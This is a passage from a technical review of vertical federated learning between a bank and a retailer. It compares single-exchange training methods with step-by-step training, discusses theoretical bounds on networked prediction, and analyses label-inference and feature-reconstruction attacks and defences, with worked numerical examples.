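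The retailer sends these embeddings once, and the bank then trains its combining model on them and its own features for as long as it likes. With a million customers and 16 numbers each, the retailer sends 64 MB, which takes about five seconds at 100 megabits per second. In the earlier example, one pass of step-by-step training took 473 seconds on the same line. The retailer must still compute and send an embedding for every new loan applicant.

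Compared with pooled training, FedOnce lost 0.3 per cent in accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 0.09 per cent on data about phishing websites. The phishing result is weaker evidence because a plain linear model on the pooled data also did well there, whereas linear models were clearly worse than FedOnce on most of the other datasets. The 17-fold reduction in data sent compared with SplitNN, mentioned earlier, was on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters.

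FedOnce also trained faster than SplitNN in tests on a single machine, where messages take almost no time. Training took 52 minutes instead of 171 on covtype, a set of 581,012 records about forest cover, and 24 minutes instead of 54 on the digits. The FedOnce researchers explain that the local models can train in parallel, whereas SplitNN has to run them all in every step. The saving was much smaller on film ratings, where training took 35 minutes instead of 40.

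Accuracy still improved when SplitNN training followed the first exchange, so the embeddings either lacked some useful information or contained it in a form that the combining model could not easily use.

Shorter embeddings leave out more information, but longer ones make it harder to find a good arrangement of the customers. On the digits dataset, accuracy was highest with embeddings of about 16 numbers. For several tabular datasets, the researchers used only three numbers.

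They also replaced the random targets with principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The number of values per record stayed the same.

| Accuracy (%) | Random targets | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Gisette (5,000 numerical features) | 96.5 | 94.1 |
| Phishing websites | 92.8 | 92.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 98.1 | 26.0 |
| KMNIST characters | 91.7 | 25.6 |

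The researchers conclude that principal components cannot represent anything as complex as an image. However, the accuracy of 26 per cent may partly reflect a problem in training the combining model, since the label holder also had its own quarter of each image and could have ignored the summaries. The result therefore doesn't clearly confirm the worry about the 100 bits, even though a reasonable summary made without labels appeared nearly useless. It is safer to conclude that the choice of summary can matter a great deal, and that a passive party without labels has no direct way of checking its choice.

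Images of digits probably favour this kind of training because they differ mainly in the shape drawn, which is also what the label records. A retailer's customers may differ most in household size or distance from the shop, which may have little to do with whether they repay a loan.

### Autoencoders and prediction without the partner

Irureta and colleagues proposed APC-VFL, a single-exchange method that also makes predictions without contacting the partner. Like Cha and colleagues' method, it uses autoencoders. An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a record into an embedding, and a decoder, which approximately reconstructs the record from the embedding. Training reduces the reconstruction error and needs no labels.

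The method has four steps, and only the first ends with a message:

1. Each party trains an autoencoder on its own features, and the passive party sends the embeddings of the aligned samples.
2. The active party joins them to its own embeddings and trains another autoencoder on the result. Its encoder produces a joint representation of each aligned record.
3. The active party trains a further encoder that receives only its own features and learns to imitate the joint representation. Training one model to reproduce what another computes is called distillation.
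4. It trains a classifier on the output of this last encoder.

For an aligned record *x* with joint representation *z*, the loss in the third step is

$$\big\|x-f(g(x))\big\|^2+\lambda\,\big\|z-g(x)\big\|^2,$$

where *g* is the encoder, *f* is its decoder and λ, which was 0.01 in the experiments, sets the weight of the imitation. For records without a match, only the first term applies, so the active party can use all of its customers.

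The embeddings in the first step are much longer than the records. In the tests on MIMIC-III, the intensive-care data, the passive party had ten to thirteen features per patient and sent 256 numbers, which increased the amount of data per patient. Irureta and colleagues found that embeddings shorter than the input worked less well in their tests. The problem of the 100 bits hardly arises here, because the embeddings have room for everything the passive party knows. Irureta and colleagues consider the embeddings safe as long as the encoder stays private, a claim the next section examines.

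The last encoder cannot add information that the bank's own columns lack. In the exclusive-or example, the best guess of the retailer's bit is the same for every customer, so a model that imitates the joint representation from the bank's data alone would predict no better than before. Distillation can help if the retailer's features are related to the bank's, or if the joint representation puts the bank's own features in a form that is easier to classify.

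Irureta and colleagues tested this with 20,000 patients, of whom 2,500 were aligned, and gave the active party between two and five features. The full method was more accurate than a model trained on the active party's own features, and the margin was wider when the active party had fewer features. Part of the gain came from the encoder alone, without help from the partner, and distillation added to it. The advantage persisted for patients not used in training. All the models used logistic regression as the classifier, so a stronger local model might have closed some of the gap.

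For the comparison with SplitNN, Irureta and colleagues left out distillation and trained the classifier directly on the joint representations, which requires the partner's embeddings for every new patient. The results therefore do not show how well the active party predicts alone. The task was to place each patient in exactly one of four classes, so the micro-F1 score equals the share of patients classified correctly.

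| Aligned patients | SplitNN, micro-F1 | SplitNN, rounds | APC-VFL, micro-F1 | APC-VFL, rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.826 | 4,290 | 0.747 | 1 |
| 7,500 | 0.770 | 3,146 | 0.747 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 0.723 | 634 | 0.742 | 1 |
| 2,500 | 0.698 | 563 | 0.728 | 1 |

SplitNN was eight points better with 10,000 patients and three points worse with 2,500. A possible explanation is that labels help the local models learn which details to keep, but only if there are enough labelled records. With few labels, local models trained on them may fit chance patterns in the sample. An autoencoder avoids that risk because it doesn't use labels.

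Several details limit the comparison. The test set had 500 patients, so each score has a sampling error of about two points. SplitNN also used far fewer rounds per patient with 5,000 patients than with 7,500. If the batch size was the same, it made less than a third as many passes over the smaller set, and it might have scored higher with more training. APC-VFL used the labels only to fit a logistic regression, and its score barely rose with four times as many patients. The active party could have trained a larger network on the same embeddings without exchanging another message, so some of the eight-point gap may be due to the simple classifier rather than to having fewer exchanges. The comparison also counts rounds rather than bytes, and the saving in bytes is much smaller, as calculated earlier.

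With 250 aligned samples of breast tumour data, both methods classified every test case correctly. With 100, APC-VFL reached 95.6 per cent and SplitNN 91.2 per cent. The test set contained 50 cases, so the difference is about two cases.

### Returning the gradients once

Some methods give the passive parties a little feedback by exchanging more than one message but far fewer than thousands. *Communication-Efficient Vertical Federated Learning with Limited Overlapping Samples* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proposes two such methods, one-shot and few-shot VFL. In one-shot VFL, each passive party sends embeddings, receives gradients and later sends new embeddings, so the method takes three messages despite its name.

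The first embeddings come from an untrained local model and are of little use for prediction. Their purpose is to obtain the returned gradients. Suppose that the bank's combining model computes a score *s* by multiplying the retailer's embedding by weights *v* and adding its own contribution. The returned gradient for a customer is then

$$(\sigma(s)-y)\,v.$$

Before training, all the scores are close to 0 and all the predicted probabilities are close to 0.5. The gradient is therefore about 0.5*v* for customers who repaid and −0.5*v* for defaulters. The retailer splits the gradients into two clusters with *k*-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points into a chosen number of clusters. Each customer's cluster then serves as a substitute label. More classes require more clusters, and the server has to send the parties the number.

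The method works because gradients reveal labels. The retailer doesn't learn which cluster contains the defaulters, though it could probably guess from the clusters' sizes. Sun and colleagues point out that the number of classes is the only information their method shares that ordinary vertical training does not.

The retailer now has substitute labels for the aligned customers and none for the rest. It trains on both groups with FixMatch, a method for partly labelled data. For an unlabelled image, FixMatch predicts the class of a slightly altered copy. If the prediction is confident, it becomes the label for a heavily altered copy of the same image. For tables, Sun and colleagues alter a record by replacing randomly chosen features with their averages, and they also add noise to the heavily altered copy. When local training ends, the retailer sends new embeddings of the aligned customers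 to the bank, which trains the final classifier on them.

In the few-shot version, the parties also send the embeddings of their unmatched records, and the server tries to identify which of these records can safely be labeled. For each record, it estimates the other party's missing embedding as a weighted average over the aligned records, giving more weight to similar ones. It then predicts the class twice, once from the party's own embedding and once with the estimate added. The record becomes a candidate for a label in the next stage of local training only if the two predictions agree and both have high confidence.

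Sun and colleagues explain this check with a case much like exclusive-or. An image has one shape in each half and is positive if the shapes match. Each party sees only one half, so any label it inferred from that half would be a guess. The check can prevent such labels, but each party still lacks the information in the other half.

Substitute labels may even do harm in a case like this. If the clusters match the final labels, the retailer trains its local model to predict default from its own bit alone, which is impossible. Nothing in this training makes the model preserve the bit in its embeddings, whereas a summary made without labels would have preserved it.

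Sun and colleagues tested the methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They cut each image in half between two parties and aligned only 256 to 2,048 of the images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, the number of messages and the amount of data sent. FedBCD took five local steps per exchange.

| | 256 aligned: accuracy | Messages | MB | 2,048 aligned: accuracy | Messages | MB |
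|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step training | 31.5 | 8,000 | 262 | 50.8 | 64,000 | 2,094 |
| FedBCD | 31.5 | 1,600 | 53 | 49.8 | 12,800 | 419 |
| One-shot VFL | 78.2 | 3 | 0.79 | 86.1 | 3 | 6.3 |
| Few-shot VFL | 78.9 | 5 | 26.4 | 87.2 | 5 | 31.9 |
| Few-shot VFL, then step-by-step training | 80.4 | 805 | 52.6 | 87.5 | 2,005 | 97.4 |

With 256 aligned images, one-shot VFL was 47 points more accurate than step-by-step training and sent about 330 times less data. The accuracy gain probably comes from the training data and has little to do with the number of messages. Step-by-step training could use only the 256 aligned images, and at 32 images per batch, its 8,000 messages amounted to 500 passes over them. One-shot VFL could also learn from tens of thousands of unmatched images. Because half a photograph usually shows what the object is, each party's model could learn the classes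 largely by itself. The result shows that local training on unmatched records can improve accuracy far more than extra exchanges when few samples are aligned, but not that three messages are as good as thousands when most samples are aligned.

The few-shot version raised accuracy by less than a point with 256 aligned images and by about one point with 2,048. Its extra communication consisted mainly of uploading the embeddings of all unmatched images. Continuing with step-by-step training added another 1.4 points with 256 aligned images and 0.3 with 2,048. In predicting credit-card defaults with 1,000 or 2,000 aligned customers, one-shot VFL reached a higher AUC than all the earlier methods Sun and colleagues tested. With 2,000 customers, it sent at least 32 times less data than step-by-step training and 10 times less than FedBCD.

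### Solving for the weights directly

Step-by-step training needs many exchanges because it approaches the best weights gradually. For some models there is a formula for the best weights, so the parties can compute them without any gradual approach. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VAFL*, use this for ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the features to the labels by least squares, with a penalty γ on large weights. With *X* for all the companies' features side by side and *y* for the labels, the solution is

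$$W=(X^{\top}X+\gamma I)^{-1}X^{\top}y.$$

For the bank and the retailer this becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix}W_B\\W_R\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}X_B^{\top}X_B+\gamma I & X_B^{\top}X_R\\ X_R^{\top}X_B & X_R^{\top}X_R+\gamma I\end{bmatrix}^{-1}\begin{bmatrix}X_B^{\top}y\\X_R^{\top}y\end{bmatrix}.$$

Each company can compute its own block on the diagonal. The blocks $X_B^{\top}X_R$ and $X_R^{\top}X_B$ combine both companies' columns, and computing them requires cooperation.

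The two customers from the section on communication cost are an example. The bank's feature is 2 for the customer who defaulted and −3 for the one who repaid, and the retailer's is 2 for both. The matrix $X^{\top}X$ has 13 and 8 on the diagonal, and the cross term is 2 × 2 + (−3) × 2 = −2. Without a penalty, the formula gives weights of 0.2 and 0.3 and scores of exactly 1 and 0. If the companies left out the cross term, each would fit the labels without accounting for the other's feature, which would give weights of 0.15 and 0.25 and scores of 0.81 and 0.04.

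Since the cross terms are sums over all customers, their number depends only on the number of features. If two companies have 100 features each, their cross terms form a block of 10,000 numbers, whether they share a thousand customers or a million. With *K* companies, there are $K^2-K$ such blocks, though half are copies of the other half with rows and columns swapped.

VAFL is not a single-message method. The parties encrypt their matrices with the Paillier scheme, which can add encrypted numbers but cannot multiply two of them. To multiply encrypted matrices *A* and *B*, a party adds random matrices $P_A$ and $P_B$ to hide them and sends the results to an auxiliary agent, which has the decryption key. The agent decrypts, multiplies and sends back the encrypted product. The party then removes the effect of the random matrices, using

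$$AB=(A+P_A)(B+P_B)-AP_B-P_AB-P_AP_B.$$

Every term to be subtracted contains at most one matrix that the party sees only in encrypted form, so the party can compute the term without help. Inverting a matrix requires similar help from the agent. The number of messages depends on the number of parties and matrix operations, not on how quickly training converges. The companies have to trust the agent not to collude with either of them, and Huang and colleagues do not aim to keep the labels confidential.

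In exact arithmetic, the result equals pooled ridge regression on the same inputs, which can be numerical features or embeddings from networks with fixed weights. Like SecureBoost's lossless guarantee, this equivalence is with a pooled model of the same kind. A pooled neural network could adapt its embeddings to the labels, which VAFL does not do.

VAFL and FedOnce have almost opposite strengths in the examples with bits. If default depended directly on the retailer's bit 17, VAFL's formula would find the right weight among all 100, because it uses every column and the retailer doesn't have to choose. But VAFL can't learn exclusive-or, even in the simple case with one bit at each company. Each bit alone is unrelated to the label, so with the +1 and −1 coding both weights are zero. Fixed networks at each company would not help, since the final model only adds the companies' contributions.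 FedOnce can learn this case with one bit from the retailer, because its combining model can be a nonlinear network.

To reduce the amount of encrypted calculation, Huang and colleagues also developed two approximate versions. In one, each party reduces its features to fewer dimensions before the joint calculation. In the other, each party first fits a model to all of its own features, and only the correction for the cross terms uses fewer dimensions. Neither version exactly matches pooled regression, but the second keeps more of what each party can predict alone.

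A single exchange can give exact results for some simple models. Huang and colleagues mention RidgeLog-V2, a method for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. It needs one exchange in each direction and produces the same estimates as pooled training, and choosing the strength of the penalty requires no further messages.

### Guarantees with little interaction

A few exchanges were often enough in the experiments, but experiments cannot establish what happens on the least favourable data. Kearns, Roth and Ryu (2025) studied this worst case in *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning*, for parties that pass on only their predictions. As in the example with *k* columns from the section on accuracy, each party in turn fits a linear model to the labels, using its own features and the prediction it received. A party receives no gradients and may have several turns.

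A single exchange can fail in the two-company example from the same section if the label is *Z* itself. The retailer has only the noise *N*, so its best prediction is 0 for everybody and its message carries no information. The bank has only *Z* − *N*. If *Z* and *N* both have variance 1, its best prediction is ½(*Z* − *N*), and the average squared error is ½. One more turn removes this error, because the retailer can double the bank's prediction and add *N* to get *Z*.

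The retailer fails here because it fits its message so closely to the label that it discards *N*, which has no predictive value alone. If it had sent *N*, as a label-free summary would, the bank could have predicted *Z* after a single message. In the 100-bit example, by contrast, the retailer failed because it knew too little about the label to choose well.

To prove a general bound, Kearns and colleagues assume that any *M* consecutive turns cover all the features, that the features have limited variance, and that the best pooled model does not need very large weights. For two companies that alternate, *M* is 2. They proved that the excess error after *D* turns, compared with the best linear model on all features, is at most of order $M/\sqrt D$. *Networked Information Aggregation for Binary Classification* extended this bound to logistic regression. Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026),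 in *Optimal Rates for Agentic Networked Information Aggregation*, have since improved it in both cases to

$$\text{excess error}\le C\,\frac{M^2}{D},$$

where *C* depends only on the limits on the weights and the features. With ten parties and 1,000 turns each, *D* is 10,000. Leaving out the constants, the bound falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

The older proof starts from the fact that the error never rises, since each party could repeat the prediction it received. The total improvement is limited, so a long sequence must contain a block of *M* turns in which the error barely falls. The predictions in this block are nearly the same, and every feature is used in the block without improving them much, so the prediction must be close to the best one. If the error falls by *e* during the block, the excess error at its end is at most of order $\sqrt{Me}$. In the older proof, *e* is of order *M*/*D*,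 which gives the old bound. Bateni and colleagues apply the same argument to the second half of the sequence. Most of the possible improvement has already happened by then, so *e* is at most of order $M^3/D^2$ and the excess error is of order $M^2/D$.

No proof can guarantee a better rate for all data when *M* is at least 8. Bateni and colleagues construct features that are nearly identical from one turn to the next, so each party can remove only a tiny part of the remaining error. In their example, the excess error stays above a constant until turn $M^2$. With ten parties, ten turns each may therefore not be enough to bring the error below that constant. However, the constant they prove is only about 0.00008, for a label with a variance between 1 and 2. The result establishes how the worst case grows with the number of parties, but it does not show that a short sequence of turns must give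 poor predictions.

For the example with *k* columns, they also raised the lower bound on the excess error after *p* passes from order 1/*p* to order $1/\sqrt p$, so halving the bound takes four times as many passes instead of twice as many.

For any fixed distribution of the data, progress is eventually much faster. Bateni and colleagues prove that each round of *M* turns multiplies the excess error by at most some number *q* below 1. If *q* is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the excess error about a thousandfold. If *q* is 0.999, halving it takes about 700 rounds. The companies would not know *q* in advance. The worst-case examples are consistent with this guarantee because they use different data for each sequence length. In Kearns and colleagues' experiments on two real datasets, the error quickly approached that of the pooled model.

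The arrangement closest to single-exchange training is a hub that receives one prediction from each party. Kearns and colleagues show that it can fail however many parties take part, because the information has to pass through several of them in sequence. In their examples, a linear model on all the features has no error, but the hub's error stays above a positive constant. More generally, if each party sees one feature and no chain of messages includes more than nine parties, there are data on which no party achieves an average squared error below 0.1.

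Receiving several predictions at once helps. *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (Bateni, 2026) considers a designer who can choose which party sees which features and who sends predictions to whom. If each party receives predictions from only one other and there are at least three features, no finite number of turns guarantees the exact pooled model for all data, even if the designer knows the distribution. If parties can receive predictions from several others, a fixed network guarantees the exact pooled model for *d* features with a longest chain of order *d* log *d*, or of order *d* if the designer knows the distribution.

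These results rule out a general guarantee for one round of predictions. They do not apply to FedOnce or APC-VFL, in which the retailer sends a longer message and does not fit it to the labels. Sending one number per customer in each of 16 turns would transfer as much data as one FedOnce message with 16 numbers per customer, but would require 16 waits instead of one.

The positive guarantees are also limited by the models they use for comparison. Kearns and colleagues extend their bound from linear models to neural networks and trees at each party, but then compare the result only with the best sum of the parties' separate contributions. For exclusive-or, the best such sum gives everybody the same prediction, so a model no better than guessing could satisfy the guarantee. The proofs also assume that every party fits its own model to the labels. In vertical learning only the bank has the labels,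 so the retailer could take its turn only if the bank gave it the labels or enough feedback to replace them.

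## What the exchanged messages reveal

In single-exchange training, the retailer receives no gradients, so it can't learn from the messages which customers defaulted. The bank, however, receives a summary that may describe every shared customer in detail. Whether this is more private than step-by-step training depends on what the companies want to keep private, and papers use "private" to mean at least four different things.

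### Four things called privacy

| What should stay private | What could reveal it | Who might learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw records | Nothing, since the protocol never sends them | Nobody |
| Features | Embeddings, predictions, gradients of the local weights | The bank |
| Labels | Returned gradients, and the local model trained with them | The retailer |
| Membership in the training data | The finished model and its predictions | Anyone who can use the model |

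The weakest privacy promise is that raw records stay with their owner. The retailer could keep that promise and still multiply every number in its database by three and send the results to the bank. If the bank knew the multiplier, it could recover every original number.

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular person was in the training data. The partners usually know this already after the matching step. The attack matters more when outsiders can query the finished model, because an outsider who learns that someone was in the training data also learns that they are a customer of both companies.

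### How the retailer can infer labels

One-shot VFL uses the fact that returned gradients reveal labels. With a linear combining model, the gradient is $(\sigma(s)-y)\,v$, so it points one way for defaulters and the opposite way for everyone else. One known defaulter is therefore enough to identify all the others.

Oscar Li and colleagues turned this into a direction-scoring attack in a 2022 paper on label leakage, which also describes an attack that uses only the length of the gradient. If 5 per cent of customers default, a model that has learned little beyond this average predicts 0.05 for everybody. The factor $\sigma(s)-y$ is then 0.05 for a customer who repaid and −0.95 for a defaulter, so the defaulter's gradient is 19 times as long. Both attacks need a separate gradient for each customer and work only with two classes, as Zou, Gu and colleagues note in *VFLAIR* (2024), a software library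 and benchmark for vertical learning.

With more than two classes, the signs of the gradient's entries can reveal the label if the server simply adds up the parties' outputs to get a score for each class. Suppose the model assigns three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second class is correct. The gradient with respect to the scores is (0.5, −0.7, 0.2), and only the correct class has a negative entry.

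Hiding the individual gradients does not always protect the labels. Suppose encryption lets the retailer see only the average gradient for its own weights over a batch. If the batch contains two customers with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) and factors of −0.269 and 0.5, the average is (−0.135, 0.25), and the signs again show who defaulted. In larger batches, the average mixes the factors of different customers, but the retailer knows its own features and can search for labels that would produce the average it observed.

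Chong Fu and colleagues (2022) inferred labels from the trained local model instead. In their model completion attack, the passive party attaches a small classifier to its local model and trains it on a few records whose labels it knows. According to *LADSG* (2025), they assumed that the attacker had 0.08 per cent of the training labels. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, that would be four per class, as in Zou and colleagues' work. A retailer that sells on credit could easily know of four customers who defaulted. In an active version of the attack, the passive party enlarges its own updates so that the combining model relies more on its embeddings.

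Zou and colleagues reran these attacks on CIFAR-10 with one active party, one passive party and no defence. The direction attack achieved an AUC above 0.97, and the attack using signs and the one using batch totals each inferred more than 97 per cent of the labels. The server had no trainable combining model in these tests, which makes the labels particularly easy to infer from the gradients.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, doubt that attacks on the local model would work as well on realistic tasks. They tested model completion and a clustering attack, in which the passive party groups its embeddings and treats each group as a class. In their view, these attacks succeed because images of the same class look alike, not because the local model has learned the labels. To test this, they merged the original classes into new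 ones, such as even and odd digits.

On photographs of house numbers (SVHN), clustering had been twice as accurate as guessing, but with the new classes it was no better than guessing. On handwritten digits, the reported accuracy fell from 85.5 to 17.0 per cent, mostly because of how accuracy is scaled. Liu, Xu and colleagues divide each accuracy by what guessing would achieve and multiply by 10 per cent, so a perfect attack on two classes would score 20 per cent. A score of 17.0 per cent means the attacker got 85 per cent of the labels right. By the same conversion, model completion got 93 per cent right.

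The paper also includes a proof that each layer of the network contains at least as much information about the labels as the layer before it. The proof assumes that the label depends on the features only through each layer's output, which is true of the model's prediction but not of the actual label. Each layer's output is computed from the features, so it cannot contain more information about the label than the features do. Later layers may still present that information in a form that is easier to use, which would fit the measurements.

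The proposed defence does not depend on the proof. It moves three layers from the passive party's local model to the server and leaves the network as a whole unchanged. The table gives the percentage of labels that the attacks inferred. Guessing would get about 10 per cent right, or about 2 per cent for the traffic signs, which have 43 classes.

| | Clustering, original cut | Clustering, three layers moved | Completion, original cut | Completion, three layers moved |
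|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.7 | 85.5 | 96.5 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 37.9 | 18.7 | 43.2 | 29.2 |
| CINIC-10 (photographs) | 44.3 | 13.8 | 52.8 | 26.5 |
| House numbers | 73.0 | 20.5 | 83.9 | 64.5 |
| Traffic signs | 55.5 | 36.3 | 79.8 | 64.7 |

The joint model's accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points. The defence works well against clustering on most of these datasets, but a passive party with a few labelled examples could still infer most of the labels on three of the five.

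The signs of the gradients revealed as much as before if the attacker could see the gradients of the class scores. Clustering the gradients worked badly, even on handwritten digits with one passive party. This is surprising because one-shot VFL depends on that step. The combining model may explain this, since with several layers at the server, the gradients of customers with the same label need not point in the same direction.

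A retailer that clustered its embeddings would presumably learn less than these image tests suggest, because shoppers don't obviously group by whether they default. It might instead use the attack in *LEA* (2026), which works through possible labellings. According to the paper's comparison of attacks, this one needs no labelled examples and can handle more than two classes, but it takes far more computing than reading signs.

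### How the bank can reconstruct features

If the bank knew that the retailer's weight was 0.3, it could calculate the feature from a contribution of 0.6, since 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. With two unknown features, many pairs of values would give the same contribution, and attackers use other knowledge to choose among them.

Xinjian Luo and colleagues (2021) trained a network to guess the missing features. The attacker runs the guesses through the joint model and adjusts the network until the resulting predictions match the real ones. In the version Zou and colleagues tested, the attacker could not look inside the passive party's model but could query it as often as needed.

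Another attack uses records the attacker already knows to train a reverse model, which turns embeddings back into features. Zou and colleagues tested it by giving the attacker access to the local model and a tenth of the training data. The attack scored above 0.97 on CIFAR-10, where the score is one minus the mean squared error. This is less impressive than it looks, because if all features lie between 0 and 1, guessing 0.5 for every feature scores at least 0.75. On handwritten digits, the outlines remained easy to recognise even with each defence at its most effective setting.

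Gradients can also reveal features if the retailer sends the bank the gradient of the retailer's weights. For a single customer, this gradient is the returned factor multiplied by the features. If the factor is −0.269 and a feature is 2, the gradient is −0.538, and the bank, which knows the factor, can divide by it to recover the feature. CAFE, an attack published by Xiao Jin and colleagues in 2021, recovers whole batches from gradients of this kind. The attack applies only to protocols that share these gradients, so it does not apply to SplitNN, where the retailer keeps them.

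### The argument from rotated data

In their 2019 paper on FedBCD, Liu and colleagues argue that the bank cannot determine the retailer's data from any number of messages. They call a party secure if infinitely many datasets would have produced the same messages.

The proof constructs these datasets by rotation. Let *x* be a customer's record, written as a row, and θ the retailer's weights. Take any matrix *U* that rotates or reflects the records without changing their lengths, so that $UU^{\top}=I$. If the retailer had the records *xU* and the weights $U^{\top}\theta$, its contribution would be

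$$(xU)(U^{\top}\theta)=x\theta,$$

the same as before. The bank would then return the same factors. The retailer's next update would be a rotated copy of the original update, and the next contributions would match as well. By induction, all later messages are identical, including those after several local steps. The proof even keeps the starting weights fixed by choosing only rotations that leave them unchanged. With at least three features, infinitely many such rotations exist.

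The argument is correct, but it assumes that all rotated datasets are equally plausible. Suppose the retailer records whether each customer has bought each of three products, and that for each product, some customer bought only that one. These customers have the records (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Rotating the first record by 45 degrees could give (0.71, 0.71, 0), which the bank can reject because every entry must be 0 or 1. A rotation preserves length, and the only records of zeros and ones with length 1 are those with a single 1. Any rotation the bank cannot reject must therefore turn these three records into one another, which only changes the order of the products. This leaves six of the infinitely many possible datasets, including the original. The bank could probably guess the order from how often people buy each product.

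Liu and colleagues acknowledge that prior knowledge may rule out some alternatives and that statistical information may leak, but they maintain that the exact raw data cannot be recovered, which is too optimistic for binary data.

Rotation also leaves some sensitive information untouched. Suppose that a batch contains only customer *i*, the step size η is known and the weights carry no penalty. The retailer's weights then move by $-\eta g_i x_i^{\top}$, where $g_i$ is the factor the bank returned, and its contribution for another customer *j* changes by

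$$-\eta\,g_i\,(x_i\cdot x_j).$$

If the bank sees customer *j*'s contribution before and after this step, it can work out $x_i\cdot x_j$. With a step size of 0.1, a factor of −0.27 and a change of 0.081, the result is 3, so the two customers have bought three of the same products. Rotating the dataset does not change this number, and the protocol counts as secure even though the bank has learned it.

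Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Reconstruction Attacks and Countermeasures of DNN training in Vertical Federated Learning*, proved a similar theorem for neural networks and then showed how to get around it. They assume that the retailer's local model is a single layer, so each number in the embedding is a weighted sum of the features. They also assume that the embedding has at least as many numbers as the retailer has features, and that the weights are not redundant. Each feature is then a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. The bank does not know the weights for these sums, but it can look for weights that give 0 or 1 for every customer.

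Suppose a retailer holds the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) for three customers. Its secret layer turns features (*a*, *b*) into (2*a* + *b*, *a* − *b*), so the bank receives (2, 1), (1, −1) and (3, 0). The bank guesses the values of one feature for the first two customers, solves for the weights that would produce those values from the numbers it received, and checks the weights on the third customer.

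| Guess for the first two customers | Weights on the embedding | Result for the third customer | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | Possible |
| 0, 1 | 1/3, −2/3 | 1 | Possible |
| 1, 1 | 2/3, −1/3 | 2 | Impossible |

The two surviving guesses are the two original columns. For *d* features, the bank must try about $2^d$ patterns, which is roughly a million for 20 features and a billion for 30. Ye and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, and this search would be infeasible with 100 features. They ran the search with up to 28 features on an ordinary rented server. A real attacker would have more time and computing power, since it can record the embeddings once and search for months.

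When the passive party used no protection, the attack recovered every 0/1 feature exactly on five datasets. Such features are common because programmers often turn a category such as blood type into several yes-or-no columns. Adding random noise reduced the model's accuracy before it reliably stopped the attack. A better defence was to alter the embeddings slightly and hide a made-up 0/1 column in them. The attack found that column instead of the real ones, and the model lost almost no accuracy.

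Moving layers to the server, as advised, protects the bank's labels, but these results suggest it may expose the retailer's data. While a retailer with only one layer has little basis for inferring the labels, it sends the bank plain weighted sums of its features.

### The argument from a secret encoder

Irureta and colleagues defend their single-exchange method, APC-VFL, with a similar argument. They consider it safe to share embeddings as long as the encoder stays secret, because infinitely many functions could turn features into embeddings. They also point out that the parties share neither models nor gradients. This removes the routes described above for inferring the labels, but the claim that the features are safe is much weaker.

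With Ye and colleagues' search, the bank recovers the features without using the encoder, even though the retailer's weights stay secret and infinitely many weights are possible. APC-VFL's encoder has two nonlinear layers, so this search would not work on it unchanged, but the example shows that keeping a function secret does not guarantee that its outputs are safe.

A bank could also use what it already knows about some customers. An encoder gives identical records identical embeddings, so if the bank knows what one customer bought, it knows the same about everyone with that embedding. If it knows about many customers, it could train a model on them. For instance, card payments show the bank how much some people spend at the shop, so it could train a model to predict this amount from the embeddings and apply it to customers who pay in cash. The bank would need examples, but not the encoder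 or permission to query it.

APC-VFL's embeddings seem well suited to such an attack because they are large enough to hold the whole record. FedOnce's three-number embeddings would have to leave more out. It is unclear how much the bank could recover in practice, because the reverse-model attack in VFLAIR had access to the local model, and Ye and colleagues studied only a single layer.

### Whether fewer exchanges reveal less

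Companies that communicate less also reveal less if leakage grows with the number of messages and the remaining messages are no more revealing than the ones they replace.

Leakage about features can grow as the active party sees predictions for more customers. *Privacy Against Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* considers a logistic regression in which the passive party has one feature and the active party knows only the signs of the weights. With enough predictions, the active party can reconstruct the feature perfectly. This might work as follows for a feature scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Over many customers, the feature's smallest and largest contributions approach those for 0 and 1, and the sign of the weight shows which is which. If contributions range from −0.2 to 1.8, a customer with a contribution of 0.8 has a value of 0.5. Reducing the number of training exchanges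 would not prevent this leakage from growing if the bank still requested all the predictions.

Repeated messages about the same customers can also reveal more. Suppose the retailer has 20 yes-or-no features and sends one number per customer. A single exchange gives the bank one weighted sum of the 20 columns. If the retailer sends numbers for the same customers again after the weights change, the bank gets another sum. After 20 sufficiently different sums, the bank could start Ye and colleagues' search, so stopping after five exchanges would prevent that search. But if the retailer sends embeddings of 20 or more numbers from a single layer, the bank can start the search after one exchange, and stopping early would not prevent it.

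Labels can leak just as quickly, and further gradients cannot reveal a label that the retailer has already inferred from the first.

The second premise is doubtful for single-exchange training. In SplitNN, the retailer's local model is trained to keep what helps predict default and may discard the rest. An autoencoder is trained to keep as much of its input as possible, so its one message may reveal more about a customer's purchases than many messages from SplitNN. The premise is more plausible for FedBCD, because its messages have the same form and length as in step-by-step training. But model completion uses the retailer's trained local model, so if local steps train that model equally well with fewer exchanges, the retailer may be able to infer just as many labels.

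VFLAIR provides a direct test for FedBCD. Its benchmark combines 11 attacks with eight defences. Eight of the attacks infer labels or features, the other three try to corrupt predictions, and none tests membership. Zou and colleagues compared step-by-step training with FedBCD at five local steps per exchange, and measured protection by

$$\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{\tfrac12A^2+\tfrac12D^2}},$$

where *A* is the attack's success and *D* the accuracy that the defence costs. A higher score means better protection. The score is 1 if the attack fails completely and the defence costs nothing, and 0.586 if a perfect attack meets a defence that costs nothing.

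The table gives average scores on handwritten digits under the benchmark's weakest defence setting, a penalty so small that it probably had little effect. The last row shows step-by-step training with a trainable combining layer at the server, which the first two systems lacked.

| | Labels, two classes | Labels, ten classes | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step training | 0.586 | 0.626 | 0.602 |
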